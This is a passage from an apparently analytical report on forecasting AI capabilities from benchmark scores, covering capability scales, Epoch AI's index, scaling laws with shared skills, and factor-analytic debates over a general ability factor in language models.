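The sensible order is only weak evidence that people belong on this scale, because the lab had removed the benchmarks most likely to disrupt that order and most groups had only two to four scores. In another experiment, the lab kept all the benchmarks and filled some of the gaps with estimated scores. Most expert groups then moved back above average people, which suggests that missing scores caused much of the original problem. But the estimates reflected what the lab already believed about experts.

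### The forecast from 2025

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that were the most capable when released. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) and projects a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

To give these units a meaning, Ho and colleagues compared capability with the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation group. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to complete it, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

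The capability fit did not use the time horizons, so their agreement with the scale supports it better than a close match to the fitted data would. This evidence is still limited, because any two measures that rise over time will be correlated.

The fitted relation is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Each 0.1-unit increase in capability multiplies the time horizon by e^0.369, or 1.45. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the time horizon grows 7.6-fold a year and doubles every 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of 5 months in their main text and 4 months in a footnote, but only the 4-month figure matches their formula. A 5-month doubling time corresponds to 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their interval.

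They translate the forecast for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks. The formula gives this figure for a capability of 4.5 if a week has 168 hours, which would make the horizon about 70 working weeks of 40 hours. At a capability of 4.4, the horizon would be 11 weeks instead of 17, so small errors on the capability scale become large errors in task length.

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate how fast training methods have improved. They assumed that a tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability in every model family, and set that amount at 0.39 units, the average for three generations of Meta's Llama models. They attributed any progress that increased compute didn't explain to better methods. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

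The slopes for the three generations ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 units. Using each slope separately gives central estimates of fourfold to 20-fold improvement a year, with a full uncertainty range from no improvement to 50-fold. The average leaves out most of this uncertainty, as full pooling did for the two benchmarks with different slopes.

### Changes in the pace of progress

Ho and colleagues tested their forecasting method by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024. The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's models. All the models that later raised the record were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues chose this start date because it was the hardest for the forecast, so the small error is somewhat reassuring. But a common scale only describes past scores, and the assumption that the trend will continue needs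 separate support.

They also designed a method for detecting accelerations. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, it typically raised an alarm within two or three months. In simulations with no acceleration, its false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that progress had accelerated by only about 2.6 (1/0.38).

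When applied to the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just below the threshold of 2. Epoch AI later analyzed the index and also found that progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024. That analysis used many of the same scores, so it is not really independent confirmation. METR's time horizon provides better support, since it comes from separate tests and showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

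The acceleration may not extend to every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures (the index, the time horizon, a combined mathematics measure and a measure based on WeirdML) and compared how well the curves predicted later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the first three measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast, but a single straight line predicted best on the WeirdML measure.

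This is a problem for a single scale, because if WeirdML depended on the same capability as the other benchmarks, its log-odds should have sped up along with the index. Epoch AI suggests that the difference may be due to WeirdML's unusual conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, a forecaster who used the index to predict WeirdML scores would have predicted an acceleration that WeirdML's results do not show.

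### The index in 2026

Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Their capabilities on the original scale were 1.81 and 2.65, so one original unit equals about 24 index points. The forecast of 0.55 units a year is therefore 13 points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16. The conversion also works well for other models. For example, it turns GPT-4's 1.60 into 125, and GPT-4's index value is 126.

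In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one to get better estimates of uncertainty (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The equation for the expected score is the same, but actual scores now vary around that score according to a beta distribution. Each benchmark has its own noise level, so noisy benchmarks have less influence. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

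The new method also handles weak links differently. Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors over a wide range, so the fit no longer pulls poorly connected groups towards zero. If two groups had no models in common, the estimated distance between them would rightly have a huge error bar. The slopes are partially pooled, with a spread estimated partly from the data. For a new benchmark with two scores, this pulls an unusual slope towards the typical one, but the method still assumes that the new benchmark is typical.

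Epoch AI estimates a full probability distribution for each model, so it can calculate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%. This probability applies only to the general scale and would have misled a forecaster who wanted to know which model was better at coding. When Epoch AI calculates the index from software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

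The next table compares the record on the index with a line that starts at GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025 and rises by 13 points a year, as Ho and colleagues forecast. The first three index values come from Epoch AI's trend data of September 2026, and the last from Bogaart and colleagues.

| Date | Record holder | Index | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153.7 |
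| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 157.5 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 161.0 |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 166.5 |

Every new record up to June 2026 was within three points of the forecast. Claude Fable 5.2 then exceeded the forecast by more than seven points, or about half a year of progress at the predicted rate, and passed the 170 points implied by the top of the forecast's interval. From Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5.2, the record rose 21 points in just under a year, while the forecast implied a rise of 13.

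This probably overstates the change in pace, because the period ends with an unusually large jump. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to data up to June 2026, rises by 14 points a year. It predicted 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top edge of that interval.

A model's index value can shift when other models or benchmarks are added, because Epoch AI fits all the data together. The change to the Bayesian method also moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra went from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November. Differences of a point or two between a forecast and the index therefore mean little, but Fable 5.2's lead over the forecast is too large for these shifts to explain.

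A high index value also doesn't guarantee success on work outside the benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested the index's top two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### Fixing the older benchmarks first

In a joint fit, a new benchmark with a few odd scores can shift the estimates for older models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, prevented this by fitting the scale in two stages. Zhu used 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks to place 782 models on the scale, in order to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability had fallen.

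In the first stage, Zhu fitted only ten anchor benchmarks. Each had at least ten scores on each side of July 1, 2024, and still separated recent models from one another. Zhu set the scale's origin and unit by giving GPQA Diamond a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In the second stage, Zhu held the difficulties and slopes of all ten anchors fixed and estimated everything else relative to them, a method test designers call fixed-parameter equating.

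A new benchmark with few scores cannot change the anchors' difficulties or slopes under this method. But a fault in an anchor affects the whole scale, and later data can't correct it. With a joint fit, the other benchmarks can at least partly offset a faulty one.

Zhu therefore checked whether models of equal capability but different release years scored equally well on each anchor. Their scores differed on six of the nine anchors the test could cover. Newer models may have seen some of the questions during training, although models from different years also differ in other ways. Developers had also reported 40% of the anchor scores themselves, compared with 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

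Leaving out the six suspect anchors hardly affected the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it had a large effect on the price estimates. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the estimated annual fall in prices at a given capability dropped from 59% to 32%. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for errors in the capability estimates, it dropped from 40% to 29%, a change within the margin of error.

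Price estimates of this kind and growth rates in units per year both depend on the distances between models as well as their order. The average capability of the models on sale, measured in standard deviations, rose by nearly the same amount with or without the suspect anchors, so the rate of progress was less sensitive to them than the price estimates were. Zhu's capability scores have a correlation of 0.930 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models, but two scales can rank models this similarly and still differ in how far apart they place them.

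## Sharing the effect of model size and training data across benchmarks

Researchers can place an AI model on a capability scale only after testing it. To forecast a model's capabilities before it is trained, they have to start from its planned inputs, usually compute or model size and training data together. Several research groups have therefore expressed capabilities as a function of these inputs, so benchmarks that depend on the same capability also share a scaling slope.

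### From separate curves to shared skills

David Owen's 2024 paper *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* fitted each benchmark separately. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, describe Owen's approach with this equation:

score = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(a + b log C)

C is training compute, σ is the logistic curve, γ is a floor for guessing (zero in some of Owen's best versions), and each benchmark has its own a and b. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Owen found a logistic curve linked scale to scores most accurately. But results on one benchmark do not affect the forecast for another. All model families also share the same curve, so if one family gets unusually good results from its compute, the difference is treated as noise.

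*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* links benchmarks through principal components, the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Across 77 models from 21 families, one component explained nearly 80% of the variation on eight benchmarks, and three explained about 97%. These components serve as a short list of capabilities S in two equations:

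log-odds of score = w · S + a

S = u log C + v

The dot means that each capability is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. Each benchmark has its own weights w and constant a, which are the same for every family, and each family has its own u and v, which are the same for every benchmark. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). An R² this high is fairly easy to reach, since the average family had fewer than four models.

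The paper's main result is that the first equation, fitted to weaker models, predicted how stronger ones such as GPT-4 would do on agent benchmarks. The prediction used GPT-4's own scores on standard benchmarks, so the method suits models that already exist. It also needs a nearly full table of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which fills gaps in a table missing 76.7% of its scores, notes that the observational tables were missing less than 5%. It still describes the observational method as better for predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone.

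Maia Polo and colleagues wanted to predict larger models before anyone trains them. Estimating a slope for every family is difficult when most families have only a few members, so they let all families share the slopes:

skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s log t

Here s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. Each skill has its own three slopes. Each family has its own α for each skill, which measures how efficiently the family turns size and data into that skill. One tested model is enough to estimate a family's efficiency. The equation comes from economics, where it describes how firms turn inputs such as labor and capital into output.

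In their main test, Maia Polo and colleagues used only the smallest model of a family to predict how its larger ones would score on 12 benchmarks. The errors were similar to or lower than those of a version in which each benchmark had its own response to size and data. Sharing skills also reduces the number of parameters. With three skills and f families, the method has 69 + 3f parameters, while separate compute curves with a level for each family on each benchmark have 36 + 12f. With the 53 families in their data, that is 228 parameters instead of 672.

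| Method | Effect of inputs | Starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Owen | One per benchmark, for all families | One per benchmark, for all families |
| *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* | One per capability and family | One per capability and family |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | One per skill, for all families | One per skill and family |

### A probability model for skills

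Cai and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind Sloth, keep its equation for skills and build a full probability model around it. This gives them standard errors for the slopes and intervals for the predictions. The calculation has four steps:

1. θ = α + βx, where x stands for log s, log t and their product
2. η = λ · θ + b
3. μ = γ + (1 − γ)/(1 + e^(−η))
4. score ~ Beta(φμ, φ(1 − μ))

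The first step gives the model's skills θ. The second combines them using the benchmark's loadings λ, which measure how strongly the benchmark depends on each skill, and adds a constant b that is higher for easier benchmarks. The third turns the result into an expected score μ, where γ is the score from guessing.

The last step lets actual scores vary around the expected score μ, as in Epoch AI's Bayesian index. The variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), so scores on a benchmark with a large φ are close to the curve.

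The method models each family's efficiency in a skill as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It therefore pools efficiencies only partially across families, whereas all families share the same slopes. It also estimates how efficiencies in different skills are correlated, so a family's mathematics results can be evidence about its logical reasoning, separately from the slopes.

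The benchmarks' slopes are linked because the same loadings also have to describe how families differ. Otherwise, with four skills and three inputs, these equations could reproduce any set of slopes for the 12 benchmarks. If two benchmarks have the same loadings, a family that is unusually efficient on one should be unusually efficient on the other, and extra size or data must raise η equally on both.

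This assumption could be wrong. A developer might train a model family on problems resembling one benchmark, which would raise its scores on that benchmark without changing how much they improve with model size. The assumption would impose no restriction with 12 skills for 12 benchmarks, so comparing different numbers of skills partly tests it.

### Anchor benchmarks and the number of skills

Scores alone cannot determine what a skill is. If a benchmark depends on mathematics and language, one could replace the two skills with their sum and difference, adjust the loadings, and predict exactly the same scores. After fitting, Maia Polo and colleagues look for an equivalent version in which each benchmark depends on few skills, then choose names for those skills.

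Cai and colleagues instead choose four anchor benchmarks in advance and let each depend on only one skill. MATH, a set of competition problems, defines the mathematics skill, IFEval defines instruction following, HellaSwag defines common sense, and BBH defines logical and linguistic reasoning. Two standard methods for simplifying loadings supported this choice, and the pattern of loadings stayed similar when they used other anchors.

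To choose the number of skills, they fitted versions with one to 12 skills and compared them using the Akaike criterion. The score improved sharply from one skill to three, which counts against a single skill behind all 12 benchmarks. It changed little after four skills and was best at six. Using 12 skills didn't improve the fit enough to offset the criterion's penalty for extra parameters, which is some support for sharing across benchmarks.

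Cai and colleagues chose four skills instead of six because three of the six were highly correlated and a four-skill model was easier to interpret. This choice is reasonable, but the standard errors of the slopes do not account for uncertainty about the number of skills.

### Different slopes for different skills

The data cover 285 open models from 170 families on the 12 benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The first version had six of these benchmarks and the second had the other six. Only 98 models appear in both versions, so about a third of the scores are missing. Fine-tuned versions of a model count as a separate family from their base model.

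The estimated slopes, with standard errors in brackets, are:

| Skill | Log model size | Log training tokens | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.774 (0.086) | 0.026 (0.024) |
| Instruction following | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.324 (0.088) | 0.154 (0.034) |
| Common sense | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.384 (0.076) | −0.039 (0.015) |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | 0.656 (0.107) | 0.445 (0.154) | 0.010 (0.050) |

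Cai and colleagues do not state their units, but their results on how best to allocate a training budget are consistent with natural logarithms, with size in billions of parameters and data in trillions of tokens. For a model with one billion parameters and one trillion tokens, doubling the size would then add 0.58 to common sense and 0.30 to mathematics, while doubling the data would add 0.27 and 0.54, respectively. These amounts are in standard deviations of efficiency between families.

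Each skill has its own unit, so it is safer to compare the slopes for size and data within a skill than across skills. The size slope is 2.2 times the data slope for common sense and 0.56 times for mathematics. If all skills had the same slopes apart from their units, these ratios would be equal, and if only total compute mattered, both would be 1. The two ratios differ by about five standard errors if the errors in the slopes are independent.

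This is good evidence against using one slope for all skills. But results on one benchmark still inform forecasts for others that load on the same skill. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, loads strongly on the mathematics skill. If new MATH results pointed to a steeper mathematics slope, the forecast for GSM8K would also become steeper, while the forecast for HellaSwag would change much less.

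The slopes themselves are less certain than their standard errors suggest. Both Maia Polo and colleagues and Cai and colleagues calculated which combination of size and data would maximize each skill for a given amount of compute. Their equations for skills are the same and their data overlap, but they reached opposite conclusions:

| Source | Skill | Compute | Best model size | Best amount of data |
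|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Reasoning, including mathematics | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 5.4 billion | 0.18 trillion |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Knowledge, including common sense | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 0.16 billion | 6.0 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 0.07 billion | 9.5 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues | Common sense | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 4.5 billion | 0.15 trillion |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the skills are defined. Sloth groups mathematics with logic puzzles and graduate-level science under a broad reasoning skill. Cai and colleagues cite *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) in support of their own pattern. That paper compared models trained with equal compute but different splits between size and data, and found that larger models did better on knowledge questions, while additional data helped more on reasoning tasks.

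The treatment of families may matter too. Models in a family often differ in size but not in amount of data. For example, all the Llama 2 models trained on 2 trillion tokens. The data slope therefore depends heavily on comparisons between families. Cai and colleagues assume that a family's efficiency is unrelated to its amount of data, but newer families have usually had both more data and better training methods. The data slope could include some of the benefit of those better methods. Sloth is less prone to this problem because it estimates each family's efficiency freely.

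All four recommendations in the table are also at the edge of the allowed range. This follows from the equation, because when the product term is small, the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to put as much as possible into the input with the steeper slope. The usual scaling law for loss differs, because a small model's loss stays high however much data it is trained on. Few people would expect a model with 70 million parameters to be the best way to get mathematical skill from that much compute. The slopes are more reliable for ordinary combinations of size and data than for extreme ones.

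### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a model family includes a tested model with 8 billion parameters, and its developer plans one with 70 billion. Both use 15 trillion training tokens. The slopes are estimates from Cai and colleagues, but all the other numbers are invented. The family's efficiency is 0.5 in mathematics and −0.2 in common sense. The benchmark has four answer options, so γ is 0.25. Its loadings are 0.6 on mathematics, 0.3 on common sense and zero on the other skills, and its b is −2.5.

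The natural logarithms of 70 and 15 are 4.25 and 2.71, and their product is 11.5. The larger model's skills are

mathematics = 0.5 + 0.432 × 4.25 + 0.774 × 2.71 + 0.026 × 11.5 = 4.73

common sense = −0.2 + 0.840 × 4.25 + 0.384 × 2.71 − 0.039 × 11.5 = 3.96

The loadings combine these into η = 0.6 × 4.73 + 0.3 × 3.96 − 2.5 = 1.53. The logistic curve turns 1.53 into 0.82, so the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.82, or 87%.

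| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics skill | 3.64 | 4.73 |
| Common-sense skill | 2.37 | 3.96 |
| η | 0.39 | 1.53 |
| Expected score | 70% | 87% |

If φ is 80, about 95% of scores for such a model should fall between 78% and 93%. This range ignores any uncertainty in the slopes, loadings and efficiencies.

Results on other benchmarks can change the forecast. Suppose the smaller model does well on several other mathematics tests, which raises the family's estimated efficiency in mathematics from 0.5 to 1.0. The forecast for the larger model then rises from 87% to 90% without any new score on the benchmark itself.

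The loadings and b still have to be estimated from the benchmark's own scores, which is a problem when every model has scored zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving models hints of varying strength and fitting one law to compute and hint level together. Small models that fail without hints may succeed with them, and their scores then help to estimate the curve without hints. The law fitted the scores closely. The study left out cases where even the largest model scored zero without hints, so it did not test the method on benchmarks that no model could yet solve unaided.

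### Prediction intervals and their width

Cai and colleagues calculated 95% prediction intervals for ten models that they had left out of the fit, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Gemma 2 9B. Each was roughly four to ten times as large as the next smaller model from its family in the data. When predicting a model's scores, they also left out any models derived from it. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores.

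The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. Scores on these two did not rise consistently with model size, so a wide interval is appropriate and more useful than a narrow one based on a shared slope.

To find out what determined the width of the intervals, Cai and colleagues recalculated them with all the parameters fixed at their estimates. Most of the width remained, so it came from the scatter of scores around the curve, which φ controls, and not from errors in the slopes or efficiencies. More data of the same kind would therefore do little to narrow the intervals. Letting φ depend on model size and data made some intervals narrower and others wider.

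The method may understate the estimation error because it treats the 170 families as independent. More than 20 of the models are versions of Llama 3 8B, but most of them count as separate families. Hardy and colleagues described this problem with related models.

Cai and colleagues also checked their standard errors on simulated data with two skills and 100 to 200 families. The 95% intervals for the slopes contained the true value 91% to 100% of the time. The intervals for loadings and for b were less reliable, and some got worse as the number of families grew. In the worst case, coverage for one benchmark's b fell from 90% with 100 families to 53% with 200.

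The same research compared the method's predictions with those of simpler ones:

| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Owen's curves, refitted | 14.2 |
| Separate curves in size and data, no family levels | 11.0 |
| Cai and colleagues, four skills | 7.1 |
| Sloth, eight versions | 5.9 to 11.7 |
| Separate curves in compute, with a level for each family | 4.8 |

The four-skill method had half the error of Owen's curves, mainly because it allowed for differences between model families. When separate curves for each benchmark also allowed for these differences, they were more accurate than the four-skill method on 11 of the 12 benchmarks. On MMLU, for example, their error was 2.6 points, compared with 9.5 for the four-skill method. The exception was MATH, where the shared skills reduced the error from 8.2 points to 3.4.

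A likely reason is that a model family can do better or worse on a particular benchmark than its four skills imply. Separate curves can capture this difference directly from a smaller relative's score on the same benchmark. Shared skills should help more when the relatives have scores only on other benchmarks, but the comparison doesn't examine those cases separately.

The logistic curve is another possible source of error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on some tasks plateaus or declines with scale, and argues that no simple formula covers all these patterns. It trains a neural network on many models and tasks to predict how accuracy will change. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws, and it also worked on model families and tasks it had not seen. This is still pooling, but the network learns what tasks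 have in common instead of assuming a shared slope. The network needs a model's accuracy from early in training, so it can't replace a forecast made before training starts.

### New families and missing scores

The ten prediction intervals do not test forecasts for a family with no smaller member in the data. (An appendix describes the test families in the method comparison as excluded from training, but a method that fits a level for each family needs at least one score from that family.) Without any scores, the family's efficiency could be anywhere on the bell curve. One standard deviation of efficiency has the same effect as a tenfold increase in size for mathematics, or about a 3.3-fold increase for common sense. Forecasts for a new developer's first model would therefore need much wider intervals than the published ones, even if the slopes were exactly right.

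The method also assumes that all families have the same slopes. Cai and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work, since base models and their fine-tuned versions may gain different amounts from extra size or data. The inputs leave out the mix of training data and the post-training methods. A change in either could make the next model in a family more efficient than its predecessors, but the method would still predict its performance using the earlier models' efficiency.

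Missing scores could also bias the estimates. The method assumes that, given a model's skills, whether a score is missing is unrelated to what the score would have been. This is plausible when a model lacks scores only because the leaderboard changed its benchmarks. It would fail if developers submitted models mainly when they expected them to do better on the current tests than their general skills implied. Cai and colleagues note that the models that appear on both leaderboards may reduce this problem but can't rule it out, and they did not model the reasons for missing scores.

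## Whether the common factor is capability, model size or release date

Capability scales and shared skills both depend on AI models that do well on one benchmark usually doing well on others. A single underlying ability would explain this. But developers also keep releasing newer and larger models that are better at nearly everything, and that alone would make scores on almost any two benchmarks correlate. In that case, a coding score mostly indicates how new or large a model is, and a forecaster who already knows the model's age and size would learn little from it about the model's ability in mathematics.

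### Strong correlation across years, none within a year

Imagine that developers release four models a year and test each in coding and mathematics. In this invented table, each cell gives the coding score first and the mathematics score second:

| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 25 | 25, 35 | 35, 25 | 35, 35 |
| 2 | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
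| 3 | 65, 65 | 65, 75 | 75, 65 | 75, 75 |

Across all 12 models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.91, and a single component accounts for 96% of their variance. Within any one year, the correlation is zero, and the two models with the higher coding scores have the same average mathematics score as the two with the lower coding scores.

Informational relevance gives the same answer in bits. Before seeing any results, we give each of the six possible mathematics scores a probability of 1/6. A coding score of 65 shows that the model comes from year 3, so its mathematics score must be 65 or 75, with probability 1/2 each. The relevance of the coding score is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, but it is zero for someone who already knows the year.

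A line fitted to all 12 models, ignoring the years, would predict that a model scoring 75 in coding beats one scoring 65 by about nine points in mathematics. Among the year 3 models, the true average difference is zero. The overall correlation can also hide a trade-off. If we keep only Models 2 and 3, the model that scores higher in coding scores lower in mathematics in each year, yet the correlation across the three years is still 0.83. The same would be true if the rows were small, medium and large models instead of years.

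### Early findings of a general factor

Psychologists have argued over a similar pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to general intelligence, or g. Researchers look for such a factor with factor analysis, which describes each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus a part specific to that test.

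Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the claim that a single factor, g, summarizes the scores well, which anyone can check, from the claim that a single capacity causes them. Critics have disputed the second claim since at least 1916, when Godfrey Thomson argued that tests drawing on overlapping sets of small abilities would correlate even without a single underlying capacity.

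Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were among the first to apply factor analysis to language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found an average correlation of 0.56 among scores on 27 tasks across 29 models. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance. All three rose with model size; their correlations with the logarithm of the parameter count were 0.70, 0.49 and 0.51. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse language modeling (−0.50). A single ability that raises every score could not explain both correlations. However, the sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted it poorly.

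In a larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people on mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance and correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. Nine of the 12 tests were parts of MMLU, which probably strengthened the factor. Ilić and Gignac called it "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only learned achievement.

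### Removing the effect of size

People have no design parameter that predicts their scores on most tests, so psychologists can usually leave one out of their statistical models. Ryan Kearns argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that omitting such a parameter is a mistake when studying AI models, and that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size.

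Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic problems. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a logistic curve for each subtask against the logarithm of the parameter count and correlated the parts of the scores that the curves did not explain. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the agreement between subtasks, but far from all of it. In the invented example, adjusting for year in the same way would have reduced the correlation from 0.91 to zero.

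The remaining 0.48 need not be due to ability, because models of the same size can differ in other ways that affect every score. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) finds that benchmark performance correlates most strongly with size and release date. It also reports that training data grew from 1 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA models to about 15 trillion for the latest models it covers. A newer 7-billion-parameter model may beat an older one of the same size on all 19 subtasks because it trained on much more text.

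A conventional factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns then fitted a factor model that used log-odds instead of raw scores and let size influence each factor. This produced two large factors instead of one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor was illusory.

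The switch to log-odds, rather than the size adjustment, probably split the factor. Kearns also fitted a version that used log-odds but left out size, and its two largest factors still explained 41% and 37% of the variance.

A factor that tracks model size is not necessarily illusory. Extra parameters might raise a single ability that improves every score, in which case the factor would be a real capability. They might instead improve 19 unrelated skills separately. In both cases, the factor would follow size closely and the correlations between subtasks would shrink after controlling for size. Controlling for size can therefore show how much of the agreement between scores is associated with size, but it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

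Kearns's prediction test is more useful to a forecaster. Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. The link between those capabilities and the hidden subtask came from the 80% of models with the lowest scores on it, and Kearns used this link to predict the top 20%. The table gives the average squared error in log-odds:

| Method | Error on the top 20% |
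|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |
| Capabilities from observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. But both methods beat size alone on all 19 subtasks, so scores on other subtasks contain a good deal of information that size does not. Because all the subtasks are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, this is evidence only that scores are informative within a benchmark family. The result could be quite different for coding and mathematics.

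### Removing the effect of release date

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead. The data came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests. They covered 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use software tools.

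The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then fitted a straight line against release date for each benchmark, subtracted it, and repeated the factor analysis, which lowered the first factor's share to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so the result is compatible with date having no effect or accounting for more than 40% of the original share. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points.

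Krakauer made a similar adjustment with 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, averaging 0.71.

A more direct check is to compare models released within a short period, which Krakauer did with four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models released after that. Krakauer reads the decline as a sign that developers have begun to specialize. The 64% figure is very weak evidence, since four unrelated tests taken by only four models would typically produce a first component of around 60%. The 92% figure is harder to dismiss, although models released in the same year can still differ greatly in size.

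Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Model rankings agreed about as well between knowledge and reasoning tests as between tests of the same kind. The findings held when the researchers separately analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, so a trend across the whole period is unlikely to be the only reason knowledge and reasoning scores correlate.

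Desai and colleagues also found a source of correlation unrelated to model size or release date. They compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks that were marked in different ways. Two benchmarks tended to produce similar rankings if both used a language model as the judge, and this predicted similarity better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. A forecaster who finds that two benchmarks agree should check whether they share a marking method before concluding that they measure the same ability.

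Date adjustments have the same limitation as size adjustments. Newer models have better data and training methods, so the trend that Zhu and Krakauer removed includes real progress. Their results show how closely benchmark scores agree among models of the same age, but not whether the progress came from one ability or many.

### The number of factors is partly a choice

The number of factors that researchers report varies widely:

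| Source | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 by the standard rule, 2 in the final model |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 or 4, depending on the rule |

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also finds a single factor, which explains 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors.

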